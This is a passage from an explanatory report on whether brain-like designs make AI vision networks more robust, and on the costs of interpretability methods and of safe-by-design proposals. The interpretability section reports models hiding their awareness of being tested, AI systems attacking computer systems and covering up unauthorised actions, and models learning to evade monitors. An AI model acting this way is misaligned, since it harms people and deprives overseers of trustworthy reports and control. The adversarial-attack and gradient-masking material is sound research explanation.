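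This front end begins with filters that respond to edges of particular sizes and orientations, with settings based on measurements of real neurons. It then imitates two types of V1 cell, one of which is less sensitive to an edge's exact position. Finally, it adds random noise that grows with each unit's activity, because real neurons' responses to the same input vary slightly. The rest of the network is conventional, and the team trained it on ImageNet as usual.

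| Network | Normal images | Under white-box attack | Blur, noise and other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| With adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Trained on noisy and restyled images | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |
| With V1 front end | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

The V1 network did almost as well under attack as an adversarially trained network, and much better on normal images. But the attacks were weak. Those that limited the change to each pixel allowed at most 1/255, while the adversarially trained network had been trained on changes four times as large. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training is still the strongest defence against the kind of attack used in training. The V1 front end also did little to improve robustness to ordinary image corruptions.

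The team then removed one component at a time. Without the noise, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points, most of the 34.7 points the front end had added. But adding the noise to a standard network without the rest of the front end gave less than half of the full improvement across attacks and corruptions. Matching biology exactly mattered much less. Accuracy under attack hardly changed when the team spread the filter settings evenly over the biological range instead of using their measured frequencies. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) found that the same change had a clearer effect on corrupted images, lowering robustness by a relative 8.72 per cent.

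The versions with and without noise predicted V1 activity about equally well, but one was far more robust than the other. A high brain-prediction score therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, even though a correlation between the two had prompted the experiment.

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) later found that the noise also protects networks that process sound. The noise makes a network's internal responses to normal and attacked inputs overlap, which weakens the attack but also reduces accuracy somewhat on normal inputs.

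In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) used structured noise, like that found in the cortex. They measured how an attack changed the activity of a small network, then injected noise with the same pattern of correlations. At one attack strength, the network correctly classified 54 per cent of a set of small clothing pictures with this noise, compared with 26 per cent with equally strong unstructured noise. Noise based on one kind of attack often helped against others. But noise based on one kind of ordinary damage, such as motion blur, did little against most other kinds, so a designer would need to know which kind to expect.

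### Training networks on brain recordings

Other researchers keep the network's design and add a second goal to its training:

total loss = classification error + λ × mismatch with the brain

The number λ sets how much the mismatch counts. In one common version, the network is penalized for responding differently to two photographs that neurons respond to similarly.

Mineault and colleagues collected the main results. Recordings from about 8,000 neurons in mouse V1 raised a network's accuracy on noisy greyscale pictures by 22.5 points. Data from 188 neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of object recognition, raised accuracy under adversarial attack by up to 20.9 points, and by up to 11.1 points on an unfamiliar set of images. These gains are large for so little data, but the studies mostly compared their networks with undefended ones.

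For a fairer comparison, Mineault and colleagues used a robust artificial network as a stand-in for the brain, since it could supply unlimited data. They trained other networks to imitate this "teacher", then attacked them. With the smallest training set, networks that learned only from the teacher's labels were right 45 per cent of the time under attack. Matching the teacher's internal activity as well raised this to 62 per cent, but adversarial training reached 68. Combining the two methods added at most one more point, which developers could also get by roughly doubling the computing power used for adversarial training. In a related test, the benefit of matching shrank and then vanished as the team added noise to the teacher's activity, which is discouraging because real brain recordings are noisy.

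Nobody knows how much recording it would take to make a network robust in this way. For the easier goal of predicting 80 per cent of the explainable variation in single neurons' responses to images, Mineault and colleagues estimate 3 hours of recording for macaque V1, 8 hours for mouse V1 and 26 hours for macaque V4, an intermediate visual area. A single session with current electrodes lasts three or four hours, so one session could provide enough data for macaque V1. But a model could predict responses to ordinary photographs very well and still be easy to attack. In 2024 the team knew of no attempt to train a network purely to imitate neural data at scale and then test its resistance to attacks.

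A follow-up study, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), makes a stronger case that brain data carry useful information. It examined networks matched to seven areas of the human visual system. Matching to later areas gave more robustness than matching to earlier ones. The advantage disappeared when researchers paired each image with the brain's response to a different image, so it did not come merely from having an extra training goal.

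The team then tried to find out what the networks had learned. Robustness had a 0.98 correlation with reliance on medium-sized detail, which people also depend on to recognise objects. But when the researchers trained networks directly to favour medium-sized detail, robustness did not improve and sometimes fell. Training them to favour coarse detail helped only modestly. Brain data evidently contain something that makes networks more robust, but engineers can't yet build it in without the data.

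### Neurons can be attacked too

People who hope to copy robustness from the brain assume that the brain's neurons are robust. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested this by attacking neurons in a monkey's IT cortex. They couldn't run backpropagation through a brain, so they built an artificial model of 21 recording sites and altered images to attack the model instead. They showed these images to the monkey, used the recorded responses to improve the model, and repeated this over six days.

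The recording sites were about ten times less sensitive to these changes than units in a standard network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The true gap with the adversarially trained networks is probably larger, because the researchers knew the networks exactly but had only an approximate model of the neurons. A barely noticeable change was enough to affect the recordings. With somewhat larger changes, a picture from a site's least preferred category, such as a dog, could produce a stronger response than pictures from its most preferred category.

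The monkey may still have recognised the dog, because an animal recognises objects by combining signals from many neurons, and errors in single neurons may cancel out. But the result weakens the case for copying IT responses unit by unit, since adversarial training already produces units that are at least as stable.

Robust networks can also classify images very differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained classifiers disagreed. For example, one classifier might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

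Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures designed around it. The average had to be 50 per cent, since exactly one of the two classifiers compared on each picture could match a person's choice. A classifier with human-like vision should still have beaten its rivals, and none of the four did. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer measure. They agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Someone who wants a robot to see the same "edge" as its owner therefore has to test for that separately.

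### Does real wiring help?

The experiments above borrow responses or general features from the brain. Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, tested FlyNet, a network whose wiring comes from a connectome. It has 45,669 model neurons and 1.5 million connections from the fruit fly's visual system. Its developers trained the remaining settings to detect motion. The new test used FlyNet to help decide whether an approaching object would hit the observer.

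FlyNet handled flicker, fog and similar disturbances fairly well, but its accuracy collapsed when the researchers designed the object's surface pattern to fool it. They also tested two control networks that had the same general layout but lacked the fly's detailed wiring. One had the same number of connections as FlyNet. Both controls were more robust than FlyNet in almost every test.

The fly's wiring had a different advantage, efficiency. FlyNet needed up to 100,000 times less computation than RAFT, a conventional system for estimating motion in video. This fits what is known about evolution, since flies evolved under pressure to save energy and wiring, but not to cope with specially designed patterns. It is also a reason not to assume that every feature of a brain evolved for robustness.

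### Spiking networks and gradient masking

Advocates of spiking networks sometimes claim that spikes resist adversarial attacks. A plausible reason is that a small change in a spiking neuron's input often has no effect on its output, which also makes these networks hard to train. But when the neuron is about to fire, a tiny change can shift the next spike by a whole time step.

*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies neurons close to their firing threshold as a key limit on the robustness of directly trained spiking networks. It proposes an additional training method to protect them, which suggests that spiking alone is not enough to make a network robust.

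Spikes can also make a network look robust when it isn't. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when its input exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the input is 0.52. The slope of the output is zero there, so an attack that follows the slope fails, even though lowering the input by just 0.03 would change the output to 0. Researchers call this gradient masking. An attacker can get round it by using a surrogate slope, as engineers do when training spiking networks. The surrogate given earlier has a slope of 0.98 at this input, so the attacker can tell which way to change the input.

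Random noise can also mask gradients, because the gradient changes with every run. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes how Anish Athalye and colleagues sorted gradient masking into types and developed attacks for them, including one that averages the gradient over many random runs. In 2018 they found that seven of nine recent defences relied on gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

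*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes two checks that help expose gradient masking: attacks with more steps should do more damage, and white-box attacks should normally beat black-box attacks, which use only the network's outputs. Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step and found that longer and stronger attacks did more damage, eventually reducing accuracy to zero, so masking is unlikely to explain most of their result. The benefit of Preble and colleagues' structured noise is less certain, because its advantage over plain noise was much smaller against a black-box attack.

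Passing one check doesn't show that a brain-like model is robust. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) presents a brain-inspired network with oscillating activity. The network was right 76.6 per cent of the time under a version of AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, adapted to random networks. A genuine defence should score higher against a black-box attack, and this one did, at 81.8 per cent. But in one test, images designed to fool a different network did more damage than AutoAttack had, so the paper warns that better attacks could lower the score further.

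The evidence on spiking networks is mixed. *MPD-SGR* (2025) reports that its defence resisted white-box attacks, black-box attacks and random noise, and that the black-box attacks did less damage than the white-box ones. This is encouraging, but the images used in the black-box attacks came from another spiking network, whose gradients could have had similar faults.

*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that one spiking design was considerably more robust than a related one, so spikes alone can't be the cause. It links the difference to sparse gradients, which give an attacker less information, and finds that greater robustness came with lower accuracy on normal inputs. Attackers can also alter the timing of spikes, as *Time Is All It Takes* (2026) describes. Spiking networks may have some natural protection, but resistance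 to ordinary gradient attacks is weak evidence of it.

### What neuroscience methods missed in a microprocessor

Some advocates of brain-like AI also hope it would be easier to understand, because neuroscientists have spent more than a century working out how to study brains. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested those methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors as it started the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

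A good explanation of the chip would describe how it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result. It would also identify the parts responsible, such as the unit that does arithmetic. The neuroscience methods revealed real patterns but did not produce this explanation.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing the wiring | Groups of transistors with similar connections | How the groups carry out a calculation |
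| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games | The rest weren't "for" a particular game; they did simple jobs such as addition |
| Relating activity to the screen | Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of a pixel | They had no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms similar to those in brains | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
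| Testing whether one region's activity predicts another's | Some true influences between parts of the chip | Other influences that certainly exist |
| Reducing all activity to a few patterns | Signals matching the chip's clock and its reading and writing of memory | What the chip was computing |

Jonas and Kording think the methods have some value. The wiring diagram, for example, made the simulation possible. They also acknowledge that brains differ greatly from processors and that better experiments, such as making the chip repeat a single operation, would have revealed more. But the chip was in most respects easier to study than a brain, with one type of transistor and no randomness. Their conclusion that more data alone won't produce understanding is convincing, and it also applies to artificial networks.

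### Does resemblance to the brain help with explanation?

Researchers can do far more with an artificial network than with a brain, whether or not the network is brain-like.

| Task | In an artificial network | In a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Read the activity | Record every unit exactly | Record a sample; Guo and colleagues had 21 sites |
| Repeat a test | Get the same result by fixing any random settings | Average over several trials, because responses vary |
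| Intervene | Set any unit or weight to any value, then restore it | Stimulate or silence some neurons, with less precision |
| Find the most damaging input | Calculate it from the network itself | Estimate it from a model and refine the estimate over days |

An artificial copy of a brain would have all the advantages in the middle column, but any conventional network has them too, so they are no reason to prefer a brain-like design. Resemblance to a brain would have to add something more, such as existing knowledge about what the parts do.

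FlyNet is a good example of how this can happen. Biologists already knew that flies detect motion by comparing signals from neighbouring points at slightly different times. To detect movement outwards from the centre of view, a circuit can calculate

(earlier inner signal × current outer signal) − (earlier outer signal × current inner signal)

If a bright spot moves outward, the inner signal is +1 and the outer signal is +1 a moment later, with zeros elsewhere. The result is +1, which indicates outward movement. If the spot turns dark on the way, the outer signal is −1 and the result is −1, which wrongly indicates inward movement. Real flies turn the wrong way when they see this kind of illusion, and people also see the motion reversed.

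Garcia-Duran and colleagues found that their adversarial patterns reversed the same calculation. Using only this formula and not the network itself, they could design a pattern that made FlyNet fail. Most attacks on artificial networks are not explained this well, and the explanation also gives biologists a prediction to test in real flies.

The explanation was possible because biologists had already worked out that circuit, and because researchers could calculate exactly how the model responded. If researchers copied a part of the brain that nobody understands, they could still calculate the model's responses, but they wouldn't already know how the circuit works. Biologists understand the circuits behind judgement and moral behaviour, which matter most to the arguments about values, much less well than a fly's motion detectors.

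### Do stronger AI models predict brain activity better?

If networks became more like brains as they became more capable, mainstream AI might acquire some of the brain's useful properties without a separate research program. For some years, this seemed to be happening with vision networks. Researchers usually test the resemblance by showing the same images to a network and an animal, then checking how well weighted sums of the network's unit activations predict each neuron's response to new images.

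Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that networks became better at predicting the responses of neurons in monkey IT cortex as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70 per cent, when the best explained roughly half of the variation. Networks with higher accuracy did worse. EVA-02, a 2023 model that outperformed people on one version of ImageNet, predicted the responses only about as well as a small network from 2019. More accurate networks also relied more on backgrounds and other features that people don't consider important. Training them to use the features people had marked as important improved their predictions, so the decline isn't inevitable.

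Other studies partly disagree. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) trained more than 600 vision models under controlled conditions. As models got larger, their behaviour kept getting closer to that of primates, but their match with neurons levelled off. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) found that better vision and language models generally matched brain activity more closely. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found a similar relationship for vision models and human brain scans.

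*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews evidence that larger language models predict brain responses better, though the gains steadily shrink as models grow. Some of the improvement may be a statistical effect, because a larger model provides more variables to base the prediction on.

The choice of measurement probably explains much of the disagreement. Brain scans average over many thousands of neurons, while electrodes pick up much finer differences. A study that includes many weak models will also tend to find improvement, even if the strongest ones have stopped improving. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) notes that earlier studies of model size reached conflicting conclusions, including one that found more complex models to be less similar to the brain.

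A more basic problem is that the scores don't separate very different models. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. Models with different designs, training data and goals tied for many brain regions. On one common measure, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

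The team then applied a stricter test. Each visual region resembles some regions more than others, and this pattern is very similar from person to person, so a model of one region should reproduce that region's pattern. Even top-ranked models often failed this test, and models that had tied on the usual score now differed sharply.

"Brain-like" is therefore a poor target unless someone specifies which property to copy and how to measure it. A developer could raise a brain-prediction score without making a network more robust, as the V1 front end with its noise removed shows. Developers would do better to aim directly at accuracy under strong attacks, or at agreement with people on difficult images, and to treat brain data as one possible means.

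### Evidence for the main claims

The image networks in these robustness experiments were far smaller and narrower than today's leading AI models, so the last column matters as much as the size of the effect.

| Claim | Best evidence | Size of effect | Shown on large current models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A V1-like front end resists attacks | Dapello and colleagues | 51.1% accuracy under weak attacks, against 16.4% for a standard network and 52.3% with adversarial training | No |
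| Training on brain recordings adds robustness | Studies collected by Mineault and colleagues; controls in Shao and colleagues | About 9 to 22 points over undefended networks; no demonstrated lead over adversarial training | No |
| A real connectome adds robustness | Garcia-Duran and colleagues | Less robust than controls in almost all tests, but up to 100,000 times less computation than RAFT | No |
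| Spikes resist attacks | *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* | Depends on the design, with a cost in normal accuracy | No |
| Robust networks see as people do | Reznik and colleagues | 67.3% agreement with people, against 81.3% between people | No; image classifiers only |
| Resemblance to the brain aids explanation | Garcia-Duran and colleagues | One type of failure traced to a known circuit | No |
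| Stronger models predict brain activity better | Linsley and colleagues against; *Brain-Language Model Alignment* for | Falls in vision above about 70% ImageNet accuracy; rises slowly with size in language | Partly; tested on large vision and language models, but not on the leading models of 2026 |

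## What does it cost to build AI that is easier to interpret?

Developers can build a model whose workings people can follow without copying a brain. They can train a mainstream model as usual and analyse it afterwards, train a similar network under constraints that keep it simple, or build a different kind of system. Analysis after training leaves the model's abilities intact but explains only part of what it does. Constraints during training have given much clearer explanations of small models, but they require a great deal of computing power. Proposals for a different kind of system are the most ambitious, and their cost is the hardest to estimate.

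### Translating a finished model's activity into words

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations carry the information the model is using, but a person can't read them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers learned a great deal from earlier tools for analysing activations, but the results were complex and still needed interpreting.

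Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to turn activations into ordinary English and back. One model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation from the model under study. The other, the reconstructor, uses only that description to recover the activation, so it does worse if the description leaves something out.

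Both start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. The team first trained the pair on summaries of texts, so that the verbalizer learned to write sensible English about an activation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer whenever the reconstructor came close to the original. The score is

1 − (average squared error / average squared distance of activations from their mean)

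A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The pairs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. The final descriptions therefore miss a fifth to two-fifths of the variation in the activations.

Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version of the model had sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The case is good evidence for the method because the faulty data could be inspected directly.

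The descriptions also suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Nobody can check a model's beliefs directly, so the team tested the claim indirectly. Descriptions suggesting this belief appeared more often in tests than in real conversations, and less often after the team made the tests more realistic.

In another experiment, Claude was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activation, and applied that change to Claude. This worked about half the time, usually changing the ending to "mouse" or "house". The descriptions therefore seem loosely connected to what the model does next.

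Their main weakness is confabulation. For a passage about a dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. The training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, and a false detail on the right theme can do that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims are more likely to be true if they recur over several neighbouring tokens. They use the descriptions mainly to find leads, which they then check by other means.

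The model under study is unchanged, so it loses no ability. But the developer pays to train two more large models, and reading every activation is expensive because the verbalizer writes a whole passage about each one. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a cheaper tool, the J++ lens, which they present as a preliminary result. It uses a single linear calculation at each layer to list words for the concepts the model is representing there. A word list is less informative than a description, so an investigator might use the lens to decide which activations to examine more closely.

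### Why Anthropic's team narrowed its aims

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour, which is the core of mechanistic interpretability. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

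Part of the reason is that developers have looked for signs of trouble in the reasoning many models write out before they answer, and this easier way of monitoring them is getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other reason is that, according to Lindsey, AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was representing internally when it acted.

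Tools that translate activations into text are practical enough that Anthropic has built monitors on them and runs those monitors on models in use. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence, which is sensible because the method sometimes invents details. Investigators lose some time to a false alarm, but nothing alerts them when a monitor misses a dangerous plan.

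Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help advanced AI go well. Two of the largest groups in the field have now given up full explanation as their main goal, though both still study how models work.

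### Training a network with very few connections

Ordinary networks are hard to explain partly because they seem to spread each concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this by training transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections.

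The training is mostly conventional, but after every step the program sets all but the largest weights in each block to zero. It keeps every weight at first, then gradually keeps fewer over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is left. The program also limits activity, so that about a quarter of the units at each point are active.

The team then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the right choice depends on whether a variable was earlier assigned a set or a string.

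A second program finds the circuit behind a task by giving every unit an on-off switch. A unit that is off stays fixed at its average activity, so it carries no information about the particular input. The program searches for the smallest set of units that can still do the task with a loss of 0.15, which means typically giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. It trains the switches using a surrogate slope, as engineers do when training spiking networks.

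These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. An early layer has one unit that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the answer.

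The researchers tested whether the circuits were responsible for the model's performance on the tasks. The model could still do a task when they fixed every part outside the task's circuit at its average value, and performance fell severely when they disabled only the circuit.

A second circuit let the team predict the model's mistakes. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and this average determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Suppose the model writes two when the average is above 0.15. A list inside another list has two opening brackets, so after 10 tokens the average is 0.2 and the model correctly writes two closing brackets. After 20 tokens the average has fallen to 0.1, and the model wrongly writes one. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment raises the average, so it should cause the model to wrongly close a simple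 list with two brackets.

Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the real model. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. This is the best result in the paper, because an explanation of a readable model predicted a fault in models not designed to be readable.

The evidence covers only very simple behaviour. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, which took about a day each. Even in the bracket circuit, the six main channels had 283 connections to other parts of the network, so the researchers doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without first knowing the task.

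A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. Together with the zero weights, which need no explanation, these make up a large share of the network. But a weight can do different things in different circuits, so an explanation that fits one kind of text may not fit another.

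### Making a model use named concepts

Another constraint is to make a model form its answer from concepts that people have named. Researchers call this a concept bottleneck. The model first gives each concept a score, then calculates the next word from the scores. Suppose it has read "The judge announced the" and gives "law" a score of 0.9 and "public speaking" a score of 0.5. The last layer might calculate the score for the word "verdict" as

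3 × law + 1 × public speaking = 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.2

A reader can see that "law" mattered most. A user who wants the model to avoid legal topics can set that concept to zero, which lowers the score for "verdict" to 0.5.

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts needed to predict language, so a model that uses only named concepts loses whatever the list leaves out. Designers can add unnamed concepts that the model learns, but people have to interpret those afterwards, as in an ordinary model. A network can also encode extra information in the exact concept scores, so that a score of 0.91 for "law" has a different effect from 0.90 for reasons unrelated to law.

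The start-up Guide Labs released a language model of this general kind, Steerling-8B, in 2026. It has 8 billion weights, far more than the weight-sparse models. Its constraint is also looser, because it makes only the last step of the calculation readable, not the many layers that produce the concept scores. A developer could learn that the concept "law" led to the word "verdict" without learning why the model gave the text a high score for law. If the developer wanted to know whether the model was deceiving its user, the explanation would be only as reliable as the score for deception.

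### Working out the safety tax

A safety tax is the capability or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer. Gao and colleagues' sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and use as ordinary models of similar ability, a figure from which one can calculate the safety tax.

If an ordinary model costs $10 million to train, then an equally capable weight-sparse model would cost

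$10 million × 100 = $1 billion

at the lower figure, and $10 billion at the higher one. Every answer would also cost 100 to 1,000 times as much, which for a popular service would soon matter more than the cost of training.

A developer with a fixed budget would pay in capability. A weight-sparse model trained with 1,000 petaflop-days would perform like an ordinary model trained with between 1 and 10, and the 2020 scaling law gives the loss to expect:

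| Model trained with 1,000 petaflop-days | Equivalent budget for an ordinary model | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 1.88 | 15.2% |
| Weight-sparse, tax of 100 times | 10 | 2.37 | 9.4% |
| Weight-sparse, tax of 1,000 times | 1 | 2.66 | 7.0% |

This is only a rough guide, because it applies a scaling law for ordinary English text to a ratio that the OpenAI team measured on small models of Python code. That ratio could also change as models grow. Gao and colleagues found that a larger network with the same number of nonzero weights was more capable and easier to interpret, and they expect better software to reduce the inefficiency. But they doubt that this kind of network will ever approach the efficiency of an ordinary one. One reason is that current chips handle full blocks of numbers much better than scattered ones,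 which is also a problem for spiking networks.

The penalty for analyzing a model after training is harder to state as one number. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed a way to measure what such an analysis misses. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. When researchers replaced a language model's original activation with the rewritten version, the model's predictions usually became about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

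This loss doesn't affect users, because the original model keeps running unchanged. The figure measures how much of the model's ability depends on what the explanation left out. It applies to the sparse autoencoders of 2024 at a single layer, and more detailed explanations would usually need several layers. But it makes the two approaches easier to compare, because weight-sparse training produces a weak model that people can explain well, while analysis of a strong model explains a much weaker version of it.

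### The case for full explanation

Leo Gao, the lead author of the weight-sparse study, still thinks researchers should try to understand networks completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao compares partial methods to debugging software by printing out a few values, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. A full explanation would be especially useful when two accounts of a model predict the same behaviour, for example when a model that behaves well might be doing so only to avoid correction. Gao also expects that understanding why a safety method works will remain useful as AI systems change, or at least give some warning before the method fails.

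The essay's evidence of progress is a comparison of circuits. In 2022, researchers used over 1,500 channels (more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each) to explain a simple behaviour in an ordinary model. The weight-sparse team used about half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, since the newer models were designed to be readable.

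Gao also writes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. Gao sees this as an advantage because it leaves plenty of room for measurable progress. These scores also show how far the field is from fully explaining any useful model, and why a team that needs results within 18 months would work on something else.

A commenter on the essay argues that the goal is out of reach because AI models absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Even to answer one narrow question, researchers would need to argue that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns their answer. Networks sometimes compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes it hard to tell what that part was doing. The commenter still wants such research to continue, because it may produce new tools and is more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

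Another commenter warns that if developers using the partial methods train a model on a monitor's results, they may teach it to hide its activity from the monitor. Deeper understanding might be harder to evade and would help developers correct the cause of a problem. The risk of hidden activity is a good reason to keep some monitors out of training, whichever kind of interpretability research is more successful.

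Full explanation may also be easier than either side assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that ordinary networks were fairly readable all along and that researchers misread the early evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers this as a working hypothesis. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an ordinary 32-billion-weight language model, about 90 per cent of neurons had one main function, 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were still unexplained. These figures count each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could explain only about 1.7 per cent of neurons, even on its most generous measure.

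On this account, many neurons that seem to have unrelated functions started with one function and developed related ones. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would think the neuron mixed unrelated things.

If Cammarata is right, much of the safety tax on weight-sparse models is unnecessary because ordinary models already provide the same benefit. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

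The results are less conclusive than the title suggests. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activity counts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a mostly favourable response, points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' models, whose designs are secret.

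It is also possible to know each neuron's job without knowing how the neurons work together, as the study of the microprocessor showed for transistors. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* found that single weights were much harder to explain in ordinary models than in sparse ones. Both findings could be true, because a neuron can have a clear job even if the thousands of weights that feed it make little sense one by one. In that case, weight-sparse training would still help people follow a calculation from beginning to end.

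### Replacing the agent with a scientist

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, argues that the danger from AI comes mainly from agents, systems that plan and act on their own in pursuit of goals. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but does not act. In June 2025, Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

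The system would have a world model that produces theories to explain observed data, and a second part that uses those theories to answer questions, giving each answer as a probability. The system would use several theories instead of relying on the most likely one.

Suppose an AI agent asks permission to change the settings of a power station. The Scientist AI gives a 90 per cent chance to a theory on which the change has a 0.1 per cent risk of causing a blackout, and a 10 per cent chance to a theory on which the risk is 30 per cent. The total risk is

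0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% ≈ 3.1%

If the operators accept a risk of at most 1 per cent, the system blocks the change. A system that used only the more likely theory would have allowed it.

Bengio and colleagues also propose using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. This is the most practical version of the idea, because companies could add the guardrail to their agents instead of replacing them with a less useful product. But the guardrail would have to understand the agent's plans well enough to judge them, so it would need to be highly capable too. Running it would also add to the cost of every action it checked.

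As a full replacement, the Scientist AI faces the same commercial pressure as the goal-free learner that Hawkins describes. Anyone who connects its answers to a program that carries them out has built an agent. The design might make its answers more honest, but it can't prevent this use.

### Proving that a system is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) defines "guaranteed safe AI" as a family of designs that require three components. A world model describes how the AI system can affect its surroundings, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model. The result is a proof that it does, or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

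A water tank shows how the parts fit together. The tank holds 100 litres, and the specification is that it must not overflow. According to the world model, water never flows in faster than 8 litres a minute. The controller checks the level once a minute and starts to close the valve if there are 80 litres or more, and the valve takes another minute to close. In the worst case, the level is just under 80 litres at one check, so 8 more litres flow in before the next check and 8 more while the valve closes:

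80 + 8 + 8 = 96 litres

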